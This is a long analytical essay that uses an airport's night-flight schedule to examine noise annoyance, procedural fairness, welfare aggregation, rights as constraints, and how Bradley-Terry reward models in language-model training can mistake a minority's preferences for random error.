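To predict noise annoyance, for example around a new runway, planners usually use an exposure-response curve, which gives the share of people who are highly annoyed at each sound level. One such curve was fitted to ICAO's 63 surveys. Survey answers measure annoyance imperfectly, however. ICAO's *White Paper on non acoustic factors in community annoyance* mentions that people's memories may mislead them when they judge a period as long as a year, and that researchers have criticised the usual measures for ignoring the time of day.

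CEDR, the association of European road authorities, estimates that sound level explains only about a third of the variation in annoyance. Predicting each person's annoyance from the sound level at their home gives squared errors about a third smaller than guessing the average for everyone. Two communities can be equally annoyed at sound levels 20 to 25 decibels apart, and a 10-decibel increase roughly doubles loudness.

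*The Social Side of Noise Annoyance* (Maris, 2008), a doctoral thesis at Leiden, reviews factors other than sound level that might explain differences in annoyance. A 1971 study by the firm Tracor found that sound level accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in annoyance, and that adding seven other factors raised this to 61 per cent. The seven included fear of a crash, sensitivity to noise, and a belief that people who could do something about the noise were behaving badly.

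Some of the variation in annoyance is between communities. Models that give each community one extra number, which raises or lowers its predicted annoyance at every sound level, account for up to 47 per cent more of the variation. But researchers can only fit that number after surveying the community, so it doesn't explain why one town is more annoyed than another. Surveys also don't show what causes what. Residents may be annoyed because they distrust the airport, or distrust it because its planes keep waking them up.

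### Being asked and being ignored

Maris ran experiments to test whether the way people are treated affects their annoyance. She argues that aircraft noise is more like being soaked by a man with a hose on a balcony than being soaked by rain. The water may be the same, but a woman soaked by the man will also care whether he apologises or laughs at her.

In the main experiment on fair treatment, 117 students worked on a reading test for fifteen minutes while listening to recordings of eleven passing aircraft. The average level was either 50 decibels, like quiet background noise, or 70, which is loud enough to interfere with speech. All the students were told by computer that there were three recordings: one with many short flights, one with a few long ones, and one in between. Half were then asked which they preferred and told that the experimenters would take this into account "as much as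 possible". Psychologists call this opportunity to express a preference "voice". The other half were told that the experimenters would choose for them.

Everyone heard the same recording, whatever they had asked for, and it was ambiguous enough that they couldn't tell whether they had got their choice.

A second experiment tested what happens when someone asks people for their preference and then ignores it. Students wrote down whether birdsong, a radio programme or aircraft would disturb them least while they read. Half had been promised the sound they chose. With these students, the experimenter looked at the form, said "Oh yeah, your preference, well…" and set the computer to aircraft sound without explanation, often while the student protested. The other half had known from the start that they would hear aircraft. After leaving out students with hearing problems and those who had chosen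 aircraft, Maris analysed the answers of 90 people.

Average annoyance, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| Treatment | 50 decibels | 70 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: not asked | 4.94 | 5.70 |
| First experiment: asked for a preference | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Second experiment: told to expect aircraft | 5.07 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment: promised a choice, then ignored | 5.55 | 6.14 |

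Asking the students made no difference at 50 decibels, but at 70 it lowered their annoyance by about half a point and explained 9 per cent of the variation. It didn't make the sound seem any quieter to them. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since the difference between the effects at the two sound levels only just reached statistical significance.

Students were more annoyed when their choice was ignored, at both 50 and 70 decibels. Being ignored explained 6 per cent of the variation in annoyance, compared with 10 per cent for the 20-decibel difference in sound. Students who were ignored were almost as annoyed at 50 decibels as students at 70 decibels who had never been promised anything.

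As Maris acknowledges, the second experiment can't separate the effect of unfair treatment from the disappointment of getting a worse sound than promised. It also doesn't show how the treatment increased annoyance. The ignored students found the experimenter less respectful, but this didn't account for their extra annoyance, and they felt they had about as much control over the sound as the others did.

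A pilot with 76 students provides much weaker evidence. The planned analysis found no significant effect of voice. A significant effect appeared at 70 decibels only, after Maris adjusted for how annoyed each student had been after the first minute, and she chose that adjustment after seeing the results. The summary of Maris, Stallen and colleagues (2007), in *Noise Annoyance*, nevertheless counts all three experiments as showing an effect, when it would be fairer to count two.

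All three experiments used students, who knew the noise would stop within minutes and dealt with an experimenter rather than a company. Maris suggests that fairness may matter more to residents, who have more at stake, but her experiments can't test that.

*Being a Fair Neighbor* (Hauptvogel, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people living around Cologne-Bonn, Düsseldorf and Dortmund airports. It asked whether the airport shared out noise fairly, made decisions fairly, explained them honestly and treated residents with respect. The fairer people thought the airport was, the less annoyed they were (correlations between −0.53 and −0.68) and the less willing they were to protest (−0.28 to −0.46). But only 1,367 people completed the survey, out of nearly 100,000 households that received a flyer, and those with strong feelings about the airport were probably more likely to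 reply. Being annoyed may also lead people to judge the airport as less fair.

Reducing noise doesn't always reduce annoyance. In 2015 Frankfurt Airport began closing two of its four runways in the hours just before and after the night curfew, to give some neighbourhoods a rest. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* (Hauptvogel, Bartels and colleagues, 2021) reports that residents hardly noticed the difference, perhaps because they could still hear the aircraft, though more softly. Only a minority of those asked had known about the closures, although they wanted them to continue.

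### Whether procedure is just another input

If being consulted or ignored changes how bad a noise feels to residents, the same ten flights can cause different amounts of discomfort. Residents may mind the flights less if they helped choose the schedule than if it was imposed on them. A model that leaves out how the airport decides will get the discomfort wrong, even if its sound measurements are perfect.

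An engineer could reply that it is easy to add procedure to the formula alongside loudness. A project for CEDR already does something similar by expressing each influence on annoyance other than sound as an "annoyance equivalent noise level shift", the change in decibels that would have the same effect. In Maris's first experiment, students who weren't asked were 0.76 points more annoyed at 70 decibels than at 50. Being asked lowered annoyance at 70 decibels by 0.51 points, equivalent to a reduction of about 13 decibels. Being ignored had the same effect as an increase of about 14 decibels. These figures assume that annoyance rises in a straight line between the only two levels tested. They shouldn't be used to plan a runway, but they show that the method can work.

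The reply is right about prediction. A model that includes procedure should predict annoyance better than one that doesn't, and it would give airports a reason to treat people well. Maris similarly argues for taking procedure seriously, because annoyance caused by bad treatment is still annoyance.

But if procedure enters the formula as a decision variable, the solver will search for the cheapest procedure that lowers the score. Asking a question on a screen costs almost nothing, far less than making engines quieter. In Maris's first experiment, giving participants a voice lowered their annoyance even though their answers could not change what anyone heard.

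Suppose a sham consultation lowers the households' total discomfort per flight from 10 to 9. The best number of flights then rises from ten to eleven, total discomfort falls from 100 to 99, and the net value rises from 50 to 60.5. In the model, everyone benefits from the consultation, although its only practical effect on residents is one more flight.

The fall in discomfort may not be real. Maris warns that people sometimes report less annoyance because they are suppressing it, and cites a study in which people who expressed less annoyance showed more physiological stress. An older experiment by Glass and Singer offers some evidence that how people are treated can change more than what they report. They exposed participants to noise at 108 decibels. Participants who were allowed to ask another person to switch it off suffered fewer after-effects, measured with tasks such as proofreading,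 than participants in a group where nobody had a switch. But the participants who were allowed to ask had a real chance of stopping the noise, which a sham consultation doesn't offer.

Residents may also find out that a consultation was a sham. Maris's second experiment gives a rough idea of how much annoyance this would add, although openly ignoring a choice someone was promised isn't quite the same as running a sham consultation. At 70 decibels, having a say lowered annoyance by 0.51 points and being ignored raised it by 0.42. An airport that cared only about the annoyance score would therefore gain from a sham if the chance of discovery was below about 55 per cent. At 50 decibels, it would gain nothing and could lose 0.48 points. The risk of discovery therefore gives airports a reason to avoid sham consultations in quieter areas, but it may not protect the people who live with the most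 noise.

One way to prevent this is to make genuine consultation a constraint. The modeller then needs a definition of "genuine" that excludes a questionnaire nobody reads. A reasonable minimum is that different answers from the residents could have led to a different schedule. An airport can check this by rerunning its decision process with other answers. Maris's first experiment would fail the test, because every student heard the same recording. The test doesn't determine how much influence residents should have, or whether the airport owes them a hearing even when the hearing doesn't reduce their annoyance.

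## Adding up discomfort across people, and limits on the total

Even if the airport measured discomfort perfectly, it would still have to combine a hundred numbers (aggregation) to choose one schedule. So far it has added them up. It could use another method, such as considering only the household that suffers most, and each method can lead to a different schedule.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

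By the 1950s many economists had given up on the idea that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities, because they saw no sound way to measure or compare them. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, revived the sum with a theorem. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises, which concern a fixed group of people and gambles over what happens to them:

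1. Each person's ranking of the gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence.
2. The overall ranking, of which gambles are better for the group, obeys the same axioms.
3. If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

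Under the Pareto principle, two gambles that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so the overall value depends only on the individual utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two schedules. Each person's expected utility from the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two schedules, and the overall value of the toss is halfway between their overall values. The rule that turns individual utilities into an overall value must therefore always turn halfway points into halfway points. Only a weighted sum, give or take a constant, does this, so the rule can't be curved to give extra weight to low utilities.

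The result is surprising because none of the premises involves adding, but critics have attacked two of them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to the overall ranking. Suppose a noisy flight has to pass over one of two identical houses, and neither choice is better overall. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin can be no better than always choosing the first house, yet many people think the coin is fairer. Against the Pareto principle, Greaves cites an argument that people's beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference as their tastes. If all the residents welcome a schedule because they wrongly think night noise is harmless, the principle favours that schedule even though it may make them ill.

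### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so a modeller can multiply one household's utilities by ten, divide its weight by ten, and get the same sum. Equal weights mean nothing until someone decides how much of one household's utility equals a unit of another's. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991, also calls Harsanyi's rules "weighted utilitarian". If we count the airport's gain as one more person's utility, every weight we tried earlier on discomfort, from a twelfth to double, satisfies all three premises.

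Rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best still compares people, and here it does so badly. If the options run from zero to twenty flights, a household that loses 0.05 per flight counts as much as one that loses 0.55. On the new scale, the first flight lowers the hundred households' combined utility by 5 and raises the airport's by about 0.1, so the total is highest with zero flights.

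Harsanyi also argued for adding up discomfort by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. If she could be in any of the hundred households, she expects to lose 0.1 per flight, a hundredth of the total, so the schedule with the lowest total also gives her the lowest expected loss. But she still has to compare life in one household with life in another. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing from behind a similar "veil of ignorance" and concluded that they would judge arrangements by the worst position rather than the average.

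### Whether the theorem adds up welfare

The economist Amartya Sen had a different objection, which was that utilities derived from gambles predict choices under risk, but he saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well off people are. The earlier resident's utility of 0.7 for ten flights, for example, may partly reflect a dislike of risk. If her utility is the square root of her well-being, her well-being at ten flights is only about 0.5 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Adding up utilities like hers would give the sum of the square roots of people's well-being instead of the total well-being that utilitarians want to maximise.

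Harsanyi replied that Sen would still be choosing policies by a weighted sum of these utilities, so refusing to call them welfare was only a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this reply misses Sen's point, but she defends Harsanyi on the ground that words such as "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory supplied one. If so, there may be no fact that makes 0.5 the resident's true well-being and 0.7 a mistake.

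Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without relying on a claim about words. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless options by adding up independent measures of welfare. They then assume she can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of gamble utilities must then rank the riskless options exactly as her sum of welfare does.

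Square roots fail this test. If two residents have a welfare of 50 each, their total is 100, the same as if one had 100 and the other 0. With equal weights, the totals of their square roots are 14.1 and 10, so that sum ranks the even split higher. Unequal weights don't help because, given some technical assumptions, the two sums can rank all options the same way only if each person's gamble utility rises in a straight line with her welfare.

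The proof assumes a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises about risk, so it won't persuade a critic of those premises. It also doesn't determine the weights, and Fleurbaey and Mongin present it as an answer to Sen, not a proof of utilitarianism. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he doesn't think their proposal settles the matter.

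### The separateness of persons

Suppose the airport finds a new route that causes each of two households 4 units of discomfort per flight and the other ninety-eight none. Total discomfort per flight falls from 10 to 8, so the best number of flights rises to twelve and the net value rises from 50 to 72. A modeller who only adds up discomfort across households has to call this an improvement, even though each of the two households now bears 48 units a night, almost nine times as much as any household bore before.

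Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it takes a method that makes sense within one life, accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, and applies it to a whole society. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who goes to the dentist bears the pain and gets the benefit, but no larger person bears the two households' loss and enjoys everyone else's gain.

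T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a case in which Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. If we add up discomfort and give each viewer's disappointment any fixed value above zero, enough viewers will outweigh his pain. Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued immediately, however many people are watching. On his view, a principle has to be justifiable to each person affected, so the viewers can't combine their complaints, and no single viewer has one as serious as Jones's.

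But refusing to add can also harm people. John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five has no duty to save the five, because no individual suffers five deaths. Most philosophers find this hard to accept, and even Scanlon tries to show that the extra people can break a tie. Alastair Norcross pointed out in 1997 that a lower speed limit would save lives but slow many journeys, and that few people think it is wrong to keep the higher one. Scanlon can reply that accepting a risk spread over everyone differs from leaving a known man in agony. That reply is weaker for an airport, which can find out exactly who lives under its flight path.

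In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve tries to explain how many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one, even though trivial harms never can. He argues that a claim to be helped counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it, and that the claims that count are then added together. To decide whether a claim is strong enough, he asks whether someone could permissibly put her own smaller interest ahead of a stranger's larger one. She might permissibly save her own leg rather than a stranger's life, but she couldn't let the stranger die to spare herself a headache. Saving enough people's legs can therefore outweigh saving one life, but preventing headaches can't, however many people would have them.

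This partial aggregation can produce circular preferences. Suppose enough legs can outweigh a life, and enough fingers can outweigh a leg, but no number of fingers can outweigh a life. Then we should save a thousand legs rather than one life, and a million fingers rather than a thousand legs, but one life rather than a million fingers. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice between two options can depend on what else is available, because a stronger claim can make a weaker one irrelevant.

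The result can also depend on how a planner divides up the decision. Suppose each night flight carries 150 passengers who gain 0.1 each, and a claim is ignored if it is less than a tenth of the strongest claim against it. If the planner judges each flight separately, a passenger's gain of 0.1 is compared with a loss of 0.55 to a household under the flight path. The gain counts, and the passengers' total of 15 exceeds the households' total of 10, so she allows the flight. If she chooses between ten flights and none, each passenger still gains 0.1, but the household loses 5.5. The passengers' gains no longer count, so she closes the airport at night.

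### How one engineering method treats a dissenter

Engineers have to combine preferences even though philosophers disagree about how to do it. *Socio-technical systems integration and design* (van Heukelum, Binnekamp and Wolfert, 2023) describes a method that at least does so openly. Each stakeholder has a curve that scores every possible cost, duration or other outcome from 0 to 100, and a weight that is divided among the outcomes they care about. Software then looks for the design with the best group score, the single number that fits all the weighted individual scores most closely.

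The study tested the method on a plan for installing 36 floating wind turbines. An energy company cared about speed and emissions, while a contractor cared about cost and making good use of its ships. The contractor was Boskalis, where van Heukelum works. The study compared the method's plan with the cheapest plan and with one designed to minimise the largest weighted dissatisfaction.

| Plan | Speed (weight 30%) | Emissions (20%) | Cost (35%) | Use of ships (15%) | Group score |
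|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 5 | 73 | 69 | 60 | 69 |
| Smallest maximum dissatisfaction | 43 | 15 | 38 | 97 | 0 |
| Best group score | 70 | 79 | 37 | 74 | 100 |

The group score of 100 means only that this plan was the best of the three. It scored 37 on cost, which mattered most to the contractor. The plan's top score is also weak evidence for the method, because the software found the plan using the same tool that produced the group scores.

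The plan with the smallest maximum dissatisfaction shows how weights can undermine a rule meant to protect whoever does worst. It scored one point higher on cost than the plan with the best group score, but 64 points lower on emissions. Its emissions score was 85 points short of perfect, but a weight of 20 per cent reduced that shortfall to 17, less than the weighted shortfall of 21.7 on cost.

A dissenter can't block a plan, but she can give it a score of zero, which lowers the group score by an amount that depends on her weight. In the turbine project, the organisers asked stakeholders several times to adjust their preferences or objectives to improve the result. This can be reasonable, since people often change their minds when they see the consequences of their demands. But it also means that organisers can raise the score by getting people to change their preferences, as well as by changing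 the plan.

Van Heukelum and colleagues also distinguish "hard" constraints, such as laws of nature and material properties, from "soft" ones, which come from people and are negotiable. The load an anchor can bear would be a hard constraint, while a resident's minimum amount of sleep would be soft and therefore negotiable.

Teuber and Wolfert (2024), in *Confronting Conflicts to Yes*, applied the method to a disputed wind farm near Oss in the Netherlands. The software selected eleven turbines when the energy company had half the weight and residents, ecologists and a health institute shared the rest, but one turbine when all four had equal weights. The numbers are illustrative and partly come from a role-playing exercise, but they show how much the result depends on the weights. The software could also set the wind speed, and the eleven turbines needed an average of 14.8 metres per second,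 which Teuber and Wolfert admit is physically impossible.

They mention that a modeller could limit noise at the walls of houses to 42 decibels instead of giving it a weight. Their formulas, as described, put the noise from the eleven turbines at about 46 decibels even in the centre of Oss, 10 kilometres away, so the limit would have ruled the turbines out. Opponents of the real project said they had nothing against windmills in principle but would take action unless the municipality came to talk to them. A residents' noise curve doesn't capture this demand for talks, whatever weight the curve is given.

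Some objectors get their own term in the optimisation problem. In *Multi-objective Optimisation for Social Cost Benefit Analysis*, Purshouse and McAlister (2013) draw on their experience of advising decision-makers to tell a fable about an island tribe choosing a new forge. The advisers propose to judge each forge by its cost and by how well it would feed the tribe. The hunters insist on a separate objective for killing animals, because cooking them is someone else's job, and the gatherers then demand one for harvesting crops. The advisers give in to both, although they know this counts the same food more than once. In a real appraisal, this would give extra weight to the groups that argued hardest.

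### A penalty and a limit

The airport can protect the ten households under the flight path by giving their discomfort more weight or by limiting it. Suppose no household may bear more than 2.75 units of discomfort a night, half of what the worst-affected bear at ten flights. Each flight adds 0.55 units for them, so the airport can run at most five, and the net value falls from 50 to 37.5. Multiplying the ten households' discomfort by about 1.9 gives the same five flights. So does a penalty of 10 for each unit of the worst-affected household's discomfort above 2.75.

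These rules lead to different results when flights become more profitable. Suppose a parcel company moves in and each flight is worth 10 more to the airport.

| Rule | Flights before | Flights after | Burden under the flight path after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's discomfort equally | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Count the ten households' discomfort 1.9 times | 5 | 15 | 8.25 |
| Penalty of 10 per unit above 2.75 | 5 | 14 or 15 | 7.7 or 8.25 |
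| Limit of 2.75 | 5 | 5 | 2.75 |

Before the parcel company arrived, nobody could have told from the schedule alone which of the last three rules the airport was using. A bigger penalty would have required a bigger gain to override it, but a large enough gain overrides any finite penalty. No gain could override an infinite penalty, but that would be the limit written another way, and it would give the households the kind of lexical priority discussed earlier.

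The limit's shadow price is the rate at which the net value would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. At five flights, another flight would add value at a rate of 10 − 5 = 5 and use up 0.55 of the worst-affected household's allowance. The shadow price is therefore 5/0.55, or about 9.1 per unit. Raising the limit from 2.75 to 2.85 would add about 0.9 to the net value, if the airport could run an extra flight on some nights. After the parcel company moves in, the shadow price rises to 15/0.55, or about 27.3.

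The shadow price is an output of the solver that measures how much more the airport would gain, per unit, if the limit were raised slightly. The airport can't exceed the limit by paying it. A penalty, by contrast, is an input, which the solver subtracts from the gain from more flights. If the airport offered 28 per unit, or 2,800, the best permitted schedule would still have five flights.

The shadow price is useful to whoever sets the limit. If it is high, they may want to check that the limit is worth keeping, or ask whether quieter aircraft would lower the price. They will need other reasons to decide what a household should have to bear. Limits can also be too rigid, since a limit makes no exception for a flight carrying a transplant organ unless someone writes one in.

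### Consent as a veto

So far, the limit applies whatever the households want. The airport could instead give each household a veto, so that it may run more than five flights only if they all consent. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between property rules, under which others need the owner's consent, and liability rules, under which they can go ahead if they pay a price set by an authority. The veto works like a property rule, and the penalty resembles a liability rule, except that the penalty is only a term in the formula and no household receives any money.

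Going from five flights to ten would gain the airport 62.5 and cost the households 50, so the airport could compensate everyone and have 12.5 left. If all one hundred households have to sign, any one of them can refuse unless it gets most of that 12.5, which is called the holdout problem. Small demands can also block the deal. If every household asks for 0.13 more than its loss, the extra demands total 13, which is more than the airport has left, and the deal falls through.

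Giving a veto only to the ten households under the flight path makes agreement easier, because they lose 27.5 in total and the airport has 35 left to bargain with. But the other ninety households lose 22.5 and may get nothing.

Governments often deal with holdouts by majority vote, or by compulsory purchase at a price set by a court. Both methods remove the veto from sincere objectors as well as from people who are bargaining. The airport can't easily tell a household that wants a better offer from one that wouldn't accept any amount, since both say no.

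Vetoes also protect whatever arrangement is already in place. If the airport started with ten flights and could refuse any cut, the households would have to pay it at least 62.5 to go down to five. The cut would be worth only 50 to them, so the airport would keep all ten flights.

### Whether a right can be a term in the objective

Mathematicians can turn any limit into a term in the objective by subtracting infinity whenever a solution breaks it. Some philosophers think they can do the same with moral rights. James Dreier in 1993 and Douglas Portmore in 2007 defended versions of this proposal, called consequentializing. They take whatever a moral theory treats as relevant to right and wrong and build it into a ranking of outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, outcomes in which someone breaks a promise rank lower. Choosing the best outcome then gives the same verdicts as the original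 theory. Portmore wanted to keep both common-sense rights and the attractive idea that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible.

An objective that minimises the number of rights violations can require violating someone's right. Suppose a neighbouring airport is about to exceed the noise limit for five households, and ours can prevent this by taking some of its flights and exceeding the limit for one. Taking the flights would reduce the number of violations, but that one household's right forbids it. Nozick called minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights" and contrasted it with treating rights as constraints on what each person may do.

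Dreier and Portmore can get the right answer by ranking outcomes from the agent's own point of view. Our airport would treat one violation of its own as worse than five by its neighbour, and the neighbour would do the reverse. The two airports would then no longer share an objective.

Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method has limits. He pointed out that if every moral theory could be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, calling a theory consequentialist would be uninformative. He defined consequentialism as maximising the good according to a single ranking, and showed that this requires everyone to share the ranking, at least one available option to be permissible in every situation, and choices from different sets of options to fit the same ranking.

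Rights that require each airport to avoid its own violations don't meet the requirement of a shared ranking. Dreier and Portmore can reply that Brown has excluded their version by definition, and this part of the dispute is largely about what to call consequentialism. Voorhoeve's rule fails instead because no ranking can put legs above a life, fingers above legs and a life above fingers. A defender could treat "saving fingers when a life was at stake" and "saving fingers when only legs were at stake" as different outcomes. But redescribing outcomes whenever the ranking fails can fit any set of verdicts, which is also the flaw in adding a term to a utility function after every surprising answer.

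The requirement that some option is always permissible matters in practice too. Suppose the airport has promised every household a limit of 2.75 and has promised a hospital six flights a night, and no schedule keeps both promises. If both are modelled as constraints, the solver reports that the problem has no solution, and someone has to decide which promise to break and what to tell the people who relied on it. If they are modelled as finite penalties instead, the solver returns the least bad schedule and labels it optimal, even though it breaks at least one promise.

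## Disagreement treated as random error

A modeller has to estimate a household's discomfort before she can weigh, cap or compensate it. She usually infers it from choices, but people who face the same options often choose differently. The standard statistical models account for this by assigning each option a hidden utility and adding random error. This works well when people want the same thing and sometimes choose by mistake, but it can misclassify a minority's preference as error when people want different things.

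### Two models of noisy choice

The Boltzmann model takes its name from a formula in physics. It makes the probability that a person picks an option proportional to

exp(β × utility)

where β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best option. Take one of the households that lose 0.05 per flight, and suppose the airport offers it a rebate of 0.08 for accepting one more. The household would come out 0.03 ahead. It accepts 65 per cent of the time if β is 20, and 90 per cent of the time if β is 73.

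The Bradley-Terry model covers choices between two options, a and b:

P(a chosen over b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

This is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, and only the gap between the two utilities matters. A gap of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several attractions of the Boltzmann model, including that it satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which adding a third option never changes the odds between the other two. Researchers have extended the model to spoken instructions, and some to people who push a robot's arm away. But people also make errors that aren't random. For example, the wording of a question can sway them, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Collecting more answers won't cancel an error that most people make in the same direction.

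Developers use the Bradley-Terry formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers. A separate network, the reward model, gives each answer a score, and the formula turns the scores of two answers into the probability of the rater's choice. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average of −ln(probability) over all comparisons. If nine raters in ten prefer answer A, this average is 0.69 when the reward model gives A a 50 per cent chance, 0.33 at 90 per cent and 0.47 at 99 per cent. The scores therefore settle where the predicted share matches the actual share.

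### Ten households become a 10 per cent error

Suppose the airport asks all hundred households whether they would accept an extra night flight in return for the rebate of 0.08. The ninety outlying households accept because they would gain 0.03 each, and the ten under the flight path refuse because they would lose 0.47 each. An analyst who doesn't know which household gave which answer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. She estimates a utility gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the offer, which corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. Her model describes a hundred identical households that all like the offer but refuse it by mistake 10 per cent of the time.

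If the airport adds the flight and pays everyone the rebate, the ninety gain 2.7 in total and the ten lose 4.7. The households' total welfare falls by 2.0 per flight, even though the model indicates a strong preference for it. The figure of 2.2 measures how lopsided the vote was, and would be the same if the ten lost a hundred times as much.

The airport could check the analyst's explanation by asking every household twice. If the refusals were independent slips, only about one of the hundred households would refuse both times, whereas if they were sincere, the same ten would refuse again. The test only works if someone records each household's answers.

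Using an average can cause a similar error. Suppose the airport measures every household's discomfort correctly but treats the median household as typical. The median loss is 0.05 per flight, so the airport estimates the total loss per flight at 5 instead of 10 and runs fifteen flights. It expects a net value of 112.5, but the true value is 37.5, down from 50 at ten flights. Each of the ten households under the flight path bears a loss of 8.25 instead of 5.5.

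The mean, 0.1 per flight, does better because it gives the right total and the right number of flights. But an airport that kept only the mean would estimate that ten flights impose 1 unit on every household, when ninety households bear 0.5 and ten bear 5.5. It also couldn't enforce the limit of 2.75 per household, because at 0.1 per flight, 27 flights would appear to comply when the true maximum is five.

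### What comparisons can't reveal

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the model's inputs. In the airport example, the hidden context is where each household lives. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

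A reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. Suppose the airport asks 100 households how to spend its noise budget. Sixty rank a rebate first, new windows second and cheap windows third, while forty rank new windows first, cheap windows second and the rebate last.

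| Option | Share preferring it to the rebate | To new windows | To cheap windows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New windows | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cheap windows | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The rebate beats each of the other options by sixty votes to forty, but the reward model ranks new windows first. If the airport had not mentioned cheap windows, which nobody put first, the rebate would have won. The sixty households could also make the rebate win by falsely claiming to prefer cheap windows to new ones. The average for new windows would then fall to 40 per cent and the average for cheap windows would rise to 50, both below the rebate's 60.

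*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of work on learning collective decisions, describes the same failure, in which an option loses under Borda count even though it beats every other option head to head. The survey also repeats a caution about comparing this kind of training with an election, because voters choose from a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers, many of them closely related. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any option any score, so a real system will only approximate a Borda count.

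Borda count also ignores how much people care, because it scores an option only by the share of other options each person likes less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons between options will, in some cases, fail to rank them by average utility. The airport's offer shows why. If the ten households under the flight path lost only 0.10 per flight instead of 0.55, they would still refuse a rebate of 0.08, so the answers would be identical. But the households as a whole would gain 2.5 from the extra flight instead of losing 2.0.

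The airport could tell these cases apart by offering 0.30, which the ten would accept if they lost 0.10 and refuse if they lost 0.55. To add up the results, it would have to assume that money is worth the same to every household. Raters choosing between two chatbot answers usually have no such scale for showing how strongly they feel. Asking them for numerical ratings would help, but it would also give more influence to whoever reports the most extreme numbers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous.

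Treating disagreement as error does little harm in one case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry still ranks options by their average utility if the hidden variation follows the same pattern for every option and is independent from one option to the next. Raters who sometimes press the wrong button because they are tired come close to meeting these conditions. The airport's ten households don't, because they differ in how badly the proposed option affects them.

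### Keeping the disagreement

Many developers collect several ratings of the same answer and keep only the majority's verdict, so the dissenting ratings never reach a statistical model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined what this discards. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each answer. The raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, including those where they differed by only one point on a five-point scale.

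Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by about 53 per cent more than using the majority's verdict did. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by about 22 per cent more than a yes-or-no choice did. Part of the gain from keeping every rating may come from having up to three times as many training examples. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent the minority better, since the minority may be the people who found an answer harmless.

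Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better than models trained on men's. But agreement was low even among people of the same sex, politics or ethnicity, so a developer who replaced the overall average with one for each group would still discard a lot of disagreement.

Majority voting is especially risky when the people an answer affects are a minority of the raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies posts that people had labelled hateful, offensive or neither, and finds that majority votes lose minority judgements about where offence becomes hatred. It cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when few raters belong to the group that a post attacks. The ten households under the flight path are in a similar position when they can be outvoted about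 the noise by ninety households in quieter places.

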